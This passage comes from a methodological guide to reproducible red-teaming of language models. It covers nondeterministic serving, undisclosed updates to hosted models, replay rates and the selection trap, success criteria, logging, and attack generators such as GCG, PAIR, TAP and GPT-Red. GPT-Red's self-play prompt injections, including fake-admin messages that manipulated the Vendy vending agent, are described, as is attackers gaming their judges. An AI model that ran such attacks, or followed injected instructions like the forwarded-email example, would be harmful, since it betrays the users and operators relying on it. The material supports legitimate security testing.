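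The remedy slows the server down. Thinking Machines' test batch took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, another serving engine. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server was handling eleven requests, one of which needed a deterministic answer. That one request cut the server's output by 56 percent, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 percent.

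The slowdown from deterministic inference has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. A tester who needs a few hundred runs on a private server can tolerate either slowdown, but the larger one was a strong reason for a company serving millions of users not to offer a deterministic mode. Even batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same output on a different chip or software version, so the tester has to keep those fixed as well.

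### Changes behind a hosted service

If an attack worked on Monday and fails on Friday with the same input and settings, the provider may have changed the model, a filter, the system prompt or the serving software. Providers often don't tell users about such changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities reported for the first token of the answer. Batching makes these probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

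They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed. On average, an endpoint changed 0.86 times per year, or roughly a 7 percent chance of a change in any one month. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two others declined to give details.

Most services do not report probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output. It searches for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, so that the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days, the outputs of 8 of 53 endpoints changed in this way. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that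 it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

These methods are cheap enough to run alongside any series of attacks, but they could miss an update to a safety filter because a prompt such as "x" is unlikely to trigger it. A tester also needs control prompts closer to the attack, including some that the system reliably refuses and some that it reliably answers. If their results shift on the same day as the attack's, the service has probably changed. If the provider still offers the older version, the tester can check more directly by running the attack on both versions on the same day.

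A service can also behave differently for different users at the same moment. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025, one of which sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. That fault affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. One tester's 40 runs in a session could therefore all go to a wrong server while a colleague's 40 all went to a correct one. Spreading the runs over several sessions and days reduces that risk.

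Another fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. Although Anthropic controlled the whole system, it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, and removed the suspect code there as a precaution.

Published research has the same difficulty. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) found 18 studies from two software engineering conferences, ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024, that used OpenAI's models and supplied their code or data. Only five were fit for reproduction. None reproduced fully, and only two did in part. The most common obstacles were missing files and unspecified software versions, and at least four studies relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn.

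One of the five studies reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs into other languages. In 15 reruns, Angermeir and colleagues never got more than 56 percent. Their results varied too little for random sampling to be a likely explanation. The original study did not state which version of GPT-4 it used, so a change of model is only one possible reason for the gap. If a tester reports an attack against "GPT-4" without giving the version, an engineer who gets a different result also can't tell whether a change of model is the cause.

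### What a tester can control

The tester can save replies and regrade them in any setting. Control over the other causes depends on who runs the system.

| Cause | Open weights on the tester's server | Hosted model | Live product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reaching the model | Full control | Control over what the tester sends, though the provider may add filters | Partial: new account, memory off, prepared mailbox |
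| Random sampling | Temperature and seed | Varies by provider, and the service may ignore the settings | Usually none |
| Server arithmetic | Batch-invariant kernels on fixed hardware and software | Usually none | None |
| Updates | Keep copies of the weights and software | Choose a dated version while it lasts, and run control prompts | Run control prompts and note the date |

With an open-weight model, a tester can try to replay an attack exactly and change one possible cause of variation at a time. This helps the tester work out how the attack operates, even when the real target is a commercial model, but the tester still has to measure the success rate on the real target.

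On a hosted model, testers can realistically aim for a stable success rate. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* recommends watching for changes in `system_fingerprint`, a code for the server configuration. If it changes, results from before and after may not be comparable.

On a live product, the tester cannot stop most of these things from changing, but can arrange the runs so that changes affect both sides of a comparison equally. To find out whether one sentence in the canteen email matters, the tester can alternate between runs with the sentence and runs without it, using fresh accounts with the same mailbox contents. An update halfway through then affects both versions. If the tester ran all of one version first, the update could look like an effect of the sentence.

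## Turning a single discovery into a repeatable test

Suppose the canteen email has just worked for the first time. The tester has one forwarded menu and does not know whether the attack will work again. To turn this result into evidence, the tester saves the run, replays the attack in fresh sessions, removes whatever the attack does not need, and writes down what counts as success. The tester then tries variants to learn whether the failure is limited to one input or affects a class of inputs, and packages the code and records so that another person can run the test.

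### Save the run and replay it

The tester first needs to save the full trace, because the mailbox, the conversation and the assistant's stored notes all change with use. The trace includes every message, every call to the model or a tool, and every result, in order. If a program transformed the attack before sending it, the trace should contain the text before and after the change. Microsoft's toolkit, PyRIT, stores both versions, partly because some of its converters give different output each time (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024).

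A fresh session is a new conversation on a test account with an empty memory and a restored copy of the mailbox. Reusing the old session would contaminate the result, because one forwarded menu in the conversation may make a second more likely. If the attack works in the old session but never in fresh ones, something in the earlier conversation or memory was probably part of the attack. The tester then has to save that material and load it before each run.

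Twenty fresh runs are a reasonable start. An attack that works 30 percent of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in all twenty. For an attack that works 1 percent of the time, that chance is 82 percent, so twenty failures may only mean that the attack rarely works. The original run doesn't belong in the count because the tester picked this email for its success. One success at discovery followed by nine failed replays is therefore a replay rate of 0 out of 9, not 1 out of 10.

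### The selection trap

An attack generator can produce dozens of discoveries in an afternoon, but many of them may have succeeded by luck. Suppose it writes 1,000 emails, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and the tester runs each one once. About ten will succeed, but they are no better than the 990 that failed, and each will succeed in only 1 percent of replays. If an engineer then runs each of the ten once, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them works.

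Real candidates are not all equally good. If *p* is a candidate's chance of success on one run, the average replay rate of the candidates that succeeded on their first run is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

where E is the average over all candidates. With 1,000 emails at 1 percent, the formula gives 1 percent. If ten of those emails instead work half the time, the tester can expect about fifteen successes, five from the good emails and ten from the others. Their average replay rate is 17 percent, although no single email has a rate anywhere near that.

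Replaying each successful email ten times separates the good emails from the lucky ones well. A good email has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least twice in ten runs, and a lucky one has a 0.4 percent chance. This takes about 150 extra runs after a search of 1,000. If the tester then picks the email with the highest score, selection has again probably made that score a little too high, so the reported replay rate should come from another batch of replays.

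*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) measured replay rates for attacks found by this kind of search. Its generator randomly alters a harmful request, for example its capitalisation and spelling, and sends one version after another until a judge flags a reply as harmful. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 78 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o.

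The researchers then resent each successful prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1. Text prompts drew a harmful reply in only 30 percent of these runs on average, images in 25 percent and audio in 15 percent. The average for text ranged from 15 percent on Gemini Pro to 46 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, prompts tended to either work or fail consistently.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness rather than finding reliable attacks, but their figures suggest that its successes are not entirely due to luck. More than half of the requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually answered took over 50 versions, so a typical version of those requests probably had no more than a few percent chance of working. That is far below the average replay rate of 46 percent, although easier requests pull the average up.

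Those models are now old, and comparable replay rates for newer ones are hard to find. Studies more often report how many attack goals testers achieved within a given number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and about 62,000 attempts (3.4 percent) succeeded. When the researchers later ran a saved selection of these attacks, ten queries were enough to produce nearly every forbidden behaviour in most models. If each saved attack had worked 1 percent of the time, ten queries would have produced only about a tenth of the behaviours, so some attacks must have worked much more often. But the result does not give the replay rate of any particular attack, because one strong attack among the ten is enough to produce a behaviour.

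*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another contest, in which successful attacks on every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. At that rate, a team that tries ten times as often will report about ten times as many successful attacks on the same target. The number of successful attacks therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

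A long search also needs a control, in which the tester resends the undisguised request as many times as the search sent disguised ones. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model. With one attempt per request, none succeeded. With 100 attempts per request, a language model acting as judge counted half of the requests as successes, although some of the replies in the experiment were incoherent or off topic. A tester who had tried 100 disguises on one of those requests might have credited the last disguise with a success that repetition alone would also have produced.

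Searches also pick up the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts one refusal in 100 as a success, a search that collects 100 refusals has a 63 percent chance of at least one false discovery. The judge that Hughes and colleagues used sometimes accepted replies that restated the request, were too short to be harmful, or tried to decode the garbled text. The researchers added filters, such as one that rejected replies of 50 words or fewer. For a single discovery, the tester can read the reply before running any replays.

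### Strip out what is not needed

The canteen email may have a greeting, three paragraphs and a signature, even though one sentence is mostly responsible for the attack's success. A shorter attack makes the cause easier to find and copying errors less likely.

The tester removes one part of the attack, runs the shorter version perhaps 40 times, and keeps the cut if the success rate does not fall much. Suppose the original email worked in 12 of 40 runs. Without the greeting it works in 11, and without the sentence naming the user it works in 1, so the tester cuts only the greeting. With a long attack, removing half the text at a time is quicker, and the tester tries smaller pieces only where a large cut stops the attack from working. The tester can also remove other emails, earlier messages and tools in the same way.

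Every cut requires a batch of runs to test, so it makes sense to stop once the attack is short enough to understand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that encouraged further cutting by paying $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Competitors could take the prize from one another by finding a shorter one. A tester preparing a report also has to keep the replay rate from falling. After twenty cuts, the tester may have kept several only because of a lucky batch, and the final version may be much weaker than the original. Running the two versions alternately in a new batch will show whether this has happened.

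### Write a success criterion that two people would apply alike

The log-based rule for the canteen email checks for a forwarding call to the second test address when the user asked only for a summary. It doesn't specify how to count cases where the assistant asks the user whether to forward the menu, attempts a call that the software rejects, or forwards some other message. The tester should decide this before the replays, because afterwards it is tempting to decide in favour of the finding.

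The tester also has to decide whether an attack counts as successful only if the assistant finishes the user's task too. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, but the paper's main results require only the attacker's. Either rule is reasonable. An assistant that forwards a menu without summarizing it has still failed, though the user is more likely to notice.

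A loose criterion for success can reverse a test's result. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the replies back into English. When they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the attack success rate across three models was 96.0 percent. When a language model judged how specific and convincing the replies were, the rate was 2.7 percent. They read 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

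When the criterion calls for judgement, the order of reading can also affect the verdict. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the practice at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. Reviewers grade the user's request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the request look malicious and a harmless one makes it look innocent. They score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working hacking tool count as providing the tool.

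To check a criterion, two people can label the same thirty saved runs separately. Where they disagree, they rewrite the criterion and try it on thirty new runs. McGregor and colleagues regret that the software at DEF CON gave participants no way to label outputs by hand. They consider manual labeling the most powerful feature they could have added, and found that the automated scores they offered confused people more than helped them.

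### Write variants to find the class

So far the tester has evidence about one input. To learn whether it belongs to a class, the tester changes the wording, the action requested, the sender or the position in the mailbox, preferably one at a time. Suppose ten rewordings and emails asking for a calendar entry work about as often as the original, but emails asking the assistant to delete a message never work. The class is then probably attacks in which a stranger makes the assistant forward something, and the engineer can look at how the software treats forwarding and deletion differently.

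Some variants should be controls, such as an email that mentions the menu but requests nothing. If the assistant still forwards the menu, it may be doing so for some reason unrelated to the stranger's request. The tester reports all the variants, including those that failed, because leaving them out would be another form of selection.

Trying the variants on a second model also helps, but the choice of model matters. NIST reports that some families of attacks in a red-teaming competition worked across many scenarios and models. Attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks developed against weaker models were not as likely to work on more robust ones. An attack that transfers from a weak model to a strong one is therefore better evidence of a widespread flaw than one that transfers from strong to weak.

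The prize for the best single submission at the 2024 DEF CON exercise went to a set of variants. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes his win in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He began with a jailbreak that switched between languages, which earned him a first payment after he added some statistics. The new $500 tier required hundreds of samples, and the organisers asked for submissions in English because the adjudicators struggled to grade Japanese and Korean.

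Shea-Blymyer searched OLMo's model card for gaps and found that it did not say whether the model was suitable for legal advice. He first tried to get the model to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked well, but he had to read every reply closely to see whether it was wrong, so he began asking about laws he had invented. In one prompt, a supposed lawyer with a case about food trucks asked for a summary of a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". OLMo supplied a summary and a bill number. Since the bill does not exist, any summary of it is false, and an evaluator with no legal training can apply that test.

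He soon had eight prompts that produced false legal information with high probability. OLMo was slow to reply, which made new prompts tedious to develop, so he submitted the eight with detailed statistics for each. The adjudicators said the report was close to qualifying for the higher tier but needed 20 distinct prompts. He wrote 12 more by changing the invented documents. The report led to a warning in the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was not meant to replace qualified professionals.

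The extra prompts made it less likely that the result depended on a few lucky phrasings. But they all asked about invented laws, so they are strong evidence that OLMo makes up the contents of non-existent laws and weaker evidence about its advice on real ones. Invented documents from other fields would have been a useful control. If OLMo had also summarised an imaginary building code or medical guideline, that would have shown that the flaw extended beyond legal advice. Fabrication in legal work is already a real problem, however. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing cases that a language model had made up.

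Shea-Blymyer is wary of what such statistics can prove. The model card said that OLMo would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. He asks whether a refusal rate of 90 percent for questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card. A tester who checks enough groups will find one below 95 percent by chance, so the tester needs to retest that group with new questions before reporting it.

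### Package the finding with a complete record

The package should let another person run the test without asking the tester anything. It contains the attack and its variants, the code that runs them, the success criterion and a record of every run so far. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes much of that record automatically. The last column of the table is based on UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, which defines the fields.

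| Field | What goes wrong without it | What an Inspect log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | A hidden character or a missing earlier message changes the result, and nobody can find the difference | The input, attached files and conversation |
| Model and version | The engineer tests another model and closes the report | The name and address of the model requested, and any fallback to a different model |
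| System prompt | A rule that the tester never mentioned blocks the attack | The tester's own system prompt, but not one that a product hides |
| Settings | The engineer uses temperature zero for an attack that needs randomness | Generation settings, including changes made during the run |
| Tools and data sources | The engineer's version of the forwarding tool asks for confirmation | Events during the run, and the configuration of the test environment |
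| Time | Nobody can tell whether the failure came before or after an update | Start and finish times for each run |
| All attempts, including failures | One success in 1,000 looks like one in one | Every run in the evaluation, but nothing typed elsewhere |
| Judge and its version | A change of judge looks like a change in the target | The judge and its settings, and software versions |

The date of a test matters even when the tester names the model. GCG is an attack generator that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the success rate of a published set of GCG attacks on GPT models fell to about 5 percent after the attacks were released, probably because of safety patches. It dates the test to 5 June 2024, so a reader who gets a different result can tell which test came first. Testing software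 also changes quickly. UK AISI published two versions of its Inspect software on 25 October 2026.

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect by default keeps the raw requests and replies for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail, so a tester who wants to preserve an attack should turn on full logging. For most large providers, Inspect also keeps the provider's ID for each request, which lets the provider find the run in its own logs. If someone corrects a score, the log can keep the old value, along with who changed it and why. UK AISI advises people to retry evaluations only from logs they trust, because retrying runs code named in the log.

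Other people can sometimes reconstruct an attack from a description. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 jailbreaks, of which 22 had official code and 8 had only the text of a paper. But they needed one language model to plan, another to write code and a third to audit the result, and few engineers will go to that trouble for a bug report.

The package also has to be easy to produce. Participants at DEF CON could submit their evidence in Inspect's format, but most used a simple web page. McGregor and colleagues say that most of the reports the panel accepted came through that page, because it was much less work.

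The nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual covers much more of the process than a log format does. It divides a red-teaming project into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Its stated priorities include reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. A team could follow the manual's phases and use Inspect to record the runs.

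NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, summarised the draft that OWASP released for comment in July. Under that draft, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it and add it to the automated tests that run when the software changes. The draft's measures include ASR and pass@k, another name for success within *k* attempts. A report that uses pass@k should also give the replay rate, because the same attack can look weak or strong depending on which figure the reader sees. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

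### Narrow and broad tests

The tester can turn the finding into a test that uses either one stripped-down email on a frozen copy of the assistant or twenty differently worded emails that try to get different things forwarded. The single-email test takes less computation and gives more consistent results, and it may replay exactly on the tester's own server. It suits an engineer who is looking for the cause, because everything except the part under study stays the same. But the assistant can pass it for a bad reason. For example, a filter that blocks the word "canteen" would bring the attack's success rate to zero, but every other attack email would still work.

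The broad test would expose that filter, but its results are harder to interpret. Suppose the tester runs each of the twenty variants ten times and 80 of the 200 runs succeed. Every variant may work four times in ten, or eight variants may work every time and the other twelve never. In the first case, the variants probably share a weakness and the outcome is random. In the second, the eight have something in common that the tester has not yet identified, and the supposed class is too wide. The package therefore needs to include the result for each variant as well as the overall rate. A broad test also depends more on the success criterion, since a rule written for menus may not fit calendar entries.

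Most serious findings warrant both tests, the narrow one to diagnose the weakness and the broad one to check whether it is gone. If there is time for only one, the choice depends on where the fault probably lies. If the software forwards mail without asking the user, one reproducible email is enough to identify the code that needs changing. If the fault is a tendency of the model, as with OLMo's invented laws, a single prompt is little evidence of how widespread it is, so the broad test is worth the extra runs even if none of its prompts triggers the fault every time.

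## Choosing and running an automated attack generator

A tester can write twenty variants of the canteen email by hand, but an attack generator can write thousands and keep changing them until one works. Most generators run the same loop: pick an attack goal, produce an attack, run the target, get a verdict from the judge, store the result, and use the verdict to revise the attack. They differ mainly in how they produce and revise attacks, which determines how much access to the target the tester needs, what a search costs, and how it is likely to go wrong.

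### How garak and PyRIT divide the loop

Garak and PyRIT split the loop into parts that a tester can replace separately.

| Step | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an attack goal | Probe | Dataset |
| Produce an attack | Probe, with optional changes by a "buff" | Attack, with optional changes by a converter |
| Run the target | "Generator" | Target |
| Judge the reply | Detector | Scorer |
| Store the result | Report file, plus a log of successful attacks | Database |
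| Revise the attack | Only in probes that react to replies | Only in attacks that react to replies |

In garak, a "generator" is the connection to the target, while the probes serve as the attack generator. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0, which has more than 190 probes. By default, garak runs all active probes, sends each prompt five times and reports how often the target failed. A tester can also select probes by name or risk category.

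PyRIT, the toolkit that Lopez Munoz and colleagues introduced, has reached version 1.2.1 and now includes a command-line scanner for repeatable assessments, a browser interface for manual testing, and a Python framework for building new attacks. Both tools can test a complete application as well as a bare model. PyRIT can also operate a product through its web page.

An indirect prompt injection needs two connections, because the attack does not go straight to the model. In Microsoft's example, a storage account receives the attack, and a second target later reads from that account. For the canteen email, the first target would be the test mailbox and the second would be the assistant.

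The harness is worth testing before the product. Garak includes a dummy target that always returns empty text and another that repeats the prompt. If a run against the first reports successful attacks, either the judge is faulty or the test counts an empty response as a failure. The tester needs to know which before interpreting real results.

### Fixed probe libraries

The simplest generator is a list of saved prompts. The software sends each prompt to the target a set number of times and passes the replies to the judge. The tester needs only permission to send prompts, and can calculate the number of calls in advance. For example, 2,000 prompts run five times each require 10,000 calls to the target.

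A fixed library is also the easiest generator to run again, if the tester records the version and settings. Garak currently runs each prompt five times by default, but an older NVIDIA guide gives the default as ten. If an attack works 10 percent of the time, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is 65 percent with ten runs and 41 percent with five. A tester who upgraded garak and kept the defaults could therefore see fewer weaknesses in an unchanged product. Releases are frequent, and Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* lists three between May and September 2026, before the current one.

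Testing typically goes wrong when a system looks safe because it was tested only with old attacks. Developers can train or filter against any public list of attacks, and Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that static tests may give a false sense of security for this reason.

In an attack library, variety matters as much as age. A small library with many kinds of attack is more informative than a large one made up of variants of a single attack. Fang and colleagues ran 30 published jailbreaks against GPT-5.1 and found an average ASR of 29.5 percent, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent. Six attacks never worked, so a library of only those six would have found nothing. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average ASR of only 9 percent, but one attack succeeded against it 82 percent of the time.

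### Optimisation over text

A second approach treats the attack as a string to improve by trial and error. If the tester has the target's weights, the search can use gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output. GCG, the generator of added character strings mentioned earlier, works this way. It looks for a string *s* that minimises

L(*s*) = −log P(*y* | *x*, *s*)

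where *x* is the harmful request and *y* is the opening of a reply that agrees to help. At each step the gradient suggests tokens to swap, the software tries a batch of swaps, and it keeps the one with the lowest L. It repeats this until the model complies or the budget runs out.

A low value of L does not guarantee success, because a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse or talk nonsense, so the judge still has to read the whole reply. The strings also tend to look strange. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that such attacks help to show the limits of a model's robustness but are unlike anything a real user would type.

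Without the weights, the software can make random changes to an attack and keep those that raise a score. The score may come from the judge or, if the service reveals them, from the probabilities of the target's tokens. A genetic algorithm also combines pieces of the highest-scoring attacks. If the target answers every attempt with the same refusal, all the candidates score alike and the software has no basis for choosing among them. The search is then no better than sending random variations until one works, as the Best-of-N method does.

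Wallace and colleagues name three common drawbacks of optimisation: it often requires the weights, it needs many queries, and its attacks transfer poorly to new models or settings. A tester can run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting attack on a hosted one. If the attack fails there, that is weak evidence that the hosted model is safe, because the attack may have been too specific to the open model.

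### Prompted attacker models

A language model can write attacks in ordinary prose and revise them based on the target's replies. The tester gives this attacker model a goal and instructions. The attacker model writes an attack, the harness runs the target on it, and the attacker model receives the target's reply and the judge's score before it tries again.

PAIR (2023) follows this basic pattern. TAP (also 2023) writes several revisions in each round, drops those that stray from the goal and continues with the highest-scoring ones. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that starts with harmless questions. PyRIT includes TAP and Crescendo.

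garak has a probe of this type for agents, named Agent Breaker. It reads a description of the agent's purpose and tools, or asks the agent about its tools if the description is missing. An attacker model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes attacks aimed at it. For the email assistant, it might concentrate on the forwarding tool without the tester having thought of a canteen menu.

The tester doesn't need access to the weights, but every attempt involves three models. With 50 attack goals and up to 20 attempts at each, the tester pays for up to 1,000 calls each to the attacker, the target and the judge. TAP's branches add more calls.

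Seeing the results of earlier attempts measurably helps an attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacker model a fixed number of queries, to use either for independent attempts or for a sequence in which it could see its earlier results. The attacker achieved more attack goals with the sequence, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased. Both conditions used the same attacker, so the feedback probably explains the difference.

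Revision is not the best choice against every target. In tests by Fang and colleagues, attacks that revised after each reply had an average ASR of 71.5 percent on GPT-4, compared with 45.0 percent for attacks that drew many candidates and kept the best. On GPT-5.1, the revising attacks averaged 26.8 percent and the others 50.9 percent. These were different published attacks with different disguises, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. The rebuilt TAP reached 86 percent on GPT-4o but 0 percent on GPT-5.1, which shows how quickly a particular generator can become ineffective as newer models appear.

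A prompted attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's robustness. It may refuse to write attacks, drift towards an easier goal, or repeat one idea with small changes. Beutel and colleagues used an attacker without safety training because a safety-trained model might refuse. The tester should read some of the attempts before concluding that the target withstood them.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

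Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker writes an attack, the judge scores the target's reply, and the training software adjusts the attacker's weights so that high-scoring attacks become more likely. After many thousands of rounds, the attacker can write strong attacks on the first attempt. Training requires access to the attacker's weights, a lot of compute, and many queries to one or more targets, but generating each attack afterwards takes little compute.

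Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They took attack goals from garak and had a larger model write examples of each goal, possible disguises and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker earned 1 point for a successful attack and 0 for an unsuccessful one, and it lost 0.2 points if its output contained no readable attack. Its ASR on the kinds of goal used in training rose from 34 to 85 percent. On new goals it rose only from 21 to 29 percent, but garak's stricter detectors judged those attacks, so the two gains are hard to compare.

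The judge is a weak point in this kind of training because the attacker learns to exploit any mistake that earns points. When Padmakumar and colleagues used a single garak detector as the reward, the attacks became less complex and exploited the detector more often. Scoring guides written for each goal reduced the problem.

Trained attackers also tend to settle on one style. Suppose role-play works in 90 percent of attempts and a fake error message works in 85 percent. The training maximises the average reward,

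Σₐ π(*a*) *r*(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the probability that the attacker writes attack *a*, and *r*(*a*) is how often that attack succeeds. The highest possible average comes from using role-play every time. Nothing in the formula gives credit for finding the second weakness. Early luck makes this worse, since a style that succeeds first becomes more common and leaves fewer attempts in which to discover others. The attacker trained by Perez and colleagues, with its constant use of the word "invisible", is an example.

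Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to correct this in 2024 by paying the attacker for variety. A language model first wrote many different attack goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then wrote a sequence of attacks on the same goal. After the first attack, its reward was

*R* = *R*(success) × *R*(diversity) × *R*(length)

The diversity term was 1 minus the new attack's similarity to the most similar earlier one, with some rescaling. Because the terms were multiplied, an attack scored almost nothing if it failed or copied an earlier one. The length term discouraged the attacker from padding an old attack with arbitrary text to make it look new. The researchers also removed the part of the similarity measure that reflected the attack goal, so that reusing a template with another topic would not count as a new style.

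Tests on jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo measured how often attacks succeeded and how diverse they were, with higher scores meaning more diversity. An attacker that was prompted but not trained succeeded 1 percent of the time and scored 0.24 for diversity. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 96 percent but cut the diversity score to 0.02. The full method succeeded 79 percent of the time and scored 0.14, recovering about half of the lost diversity.

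Those success rates count any reply that a moderation classifier flagged. When a judge checked whether the reply met the specific goal, the attackers trained on sequences succeeded only 3 percent of the time. They had learned varied ways to trigger the classifier while mostly ignoring their instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues later found that a diversity reward sometimes improved both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. OpenAI used another remedy for GPT-Red, which was to train the attacker against many different targets.

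### How OpenAI built GPT-Red

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it mainly to write prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues call the models under attack "defenders".

For indirect injections, GPT-Red could change only what an outsider might plausibly control, such as one search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. It couldn't change the user's instruction files or how the defender's tools worked. Its input usually included the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack.

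GPT-Red had a terminal and a tool named `defender_model`. It wrote an attack to a file and passed the file's location to the tool. The tool put the attack in its assigned place, ran the defender and returned a record of what the defender did, often with token probabilities and comments from judges. GPT-Red could then edit the file and try again. It could also write code to produce many variants, and in one case it used the tool to find a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

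Training used self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders improve against each other. Each round had seven steps:

1. The software picked a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chose the place for the attack and an attack goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tried out attacks with the tool and submitted one. The software discarded the trial runs.
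4. The software checked that the attack was valid and gave an invalid one a reward of zero.
5. It inserted the submitted attack and ran the defender from that point.
6. It rewarded GPT-Red for achieving the attack goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. It updated both models.

The fresh run in step 5 guards against the selection trap, because an attack that worked once by luck during the trials will usually fail when the defender runs again. Over many rounds, an attack with a clear pass-or-fail goal earns an average reward equal to its replay rate, so training favours attacks that work repeatedly. The defender could resist every attack by refusing to do anything, so step 6 also rewards it for doing the user's task.

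Step 4 prevents the attacker from succeeding in ways that a real attacker could not. For example, programs and language models checked that a fake tool result had the right format and was not too long. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for a translation, since the reply would give the user no new information.

In OpenAI's experiments, some dubious attacks were still counted as successes. In one, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic judge counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this, so a person should inspect a sample of successes even when a generator has its own validity checks.

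OpenAI used several defenders because, in early attempts, an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the defenders resist different attacks, a trick that works on some of them earns no reward against others, so the attacker has to look for another weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks found against one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. When OpenAI trained the attacker while leaving the defender unchanged, the resulting attacker was better against that defender but worse against unfamiliar models.

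OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on Vendy, a product outside its training. Vendy is an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods. GPT-Red received a description of the system, access to a simulated copy and three attack goals: get Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

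GPT-Red tested many messages on the simulation and then sent its attack to the live agent. It achieved all three goals, using fake metadata to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it announced the result.

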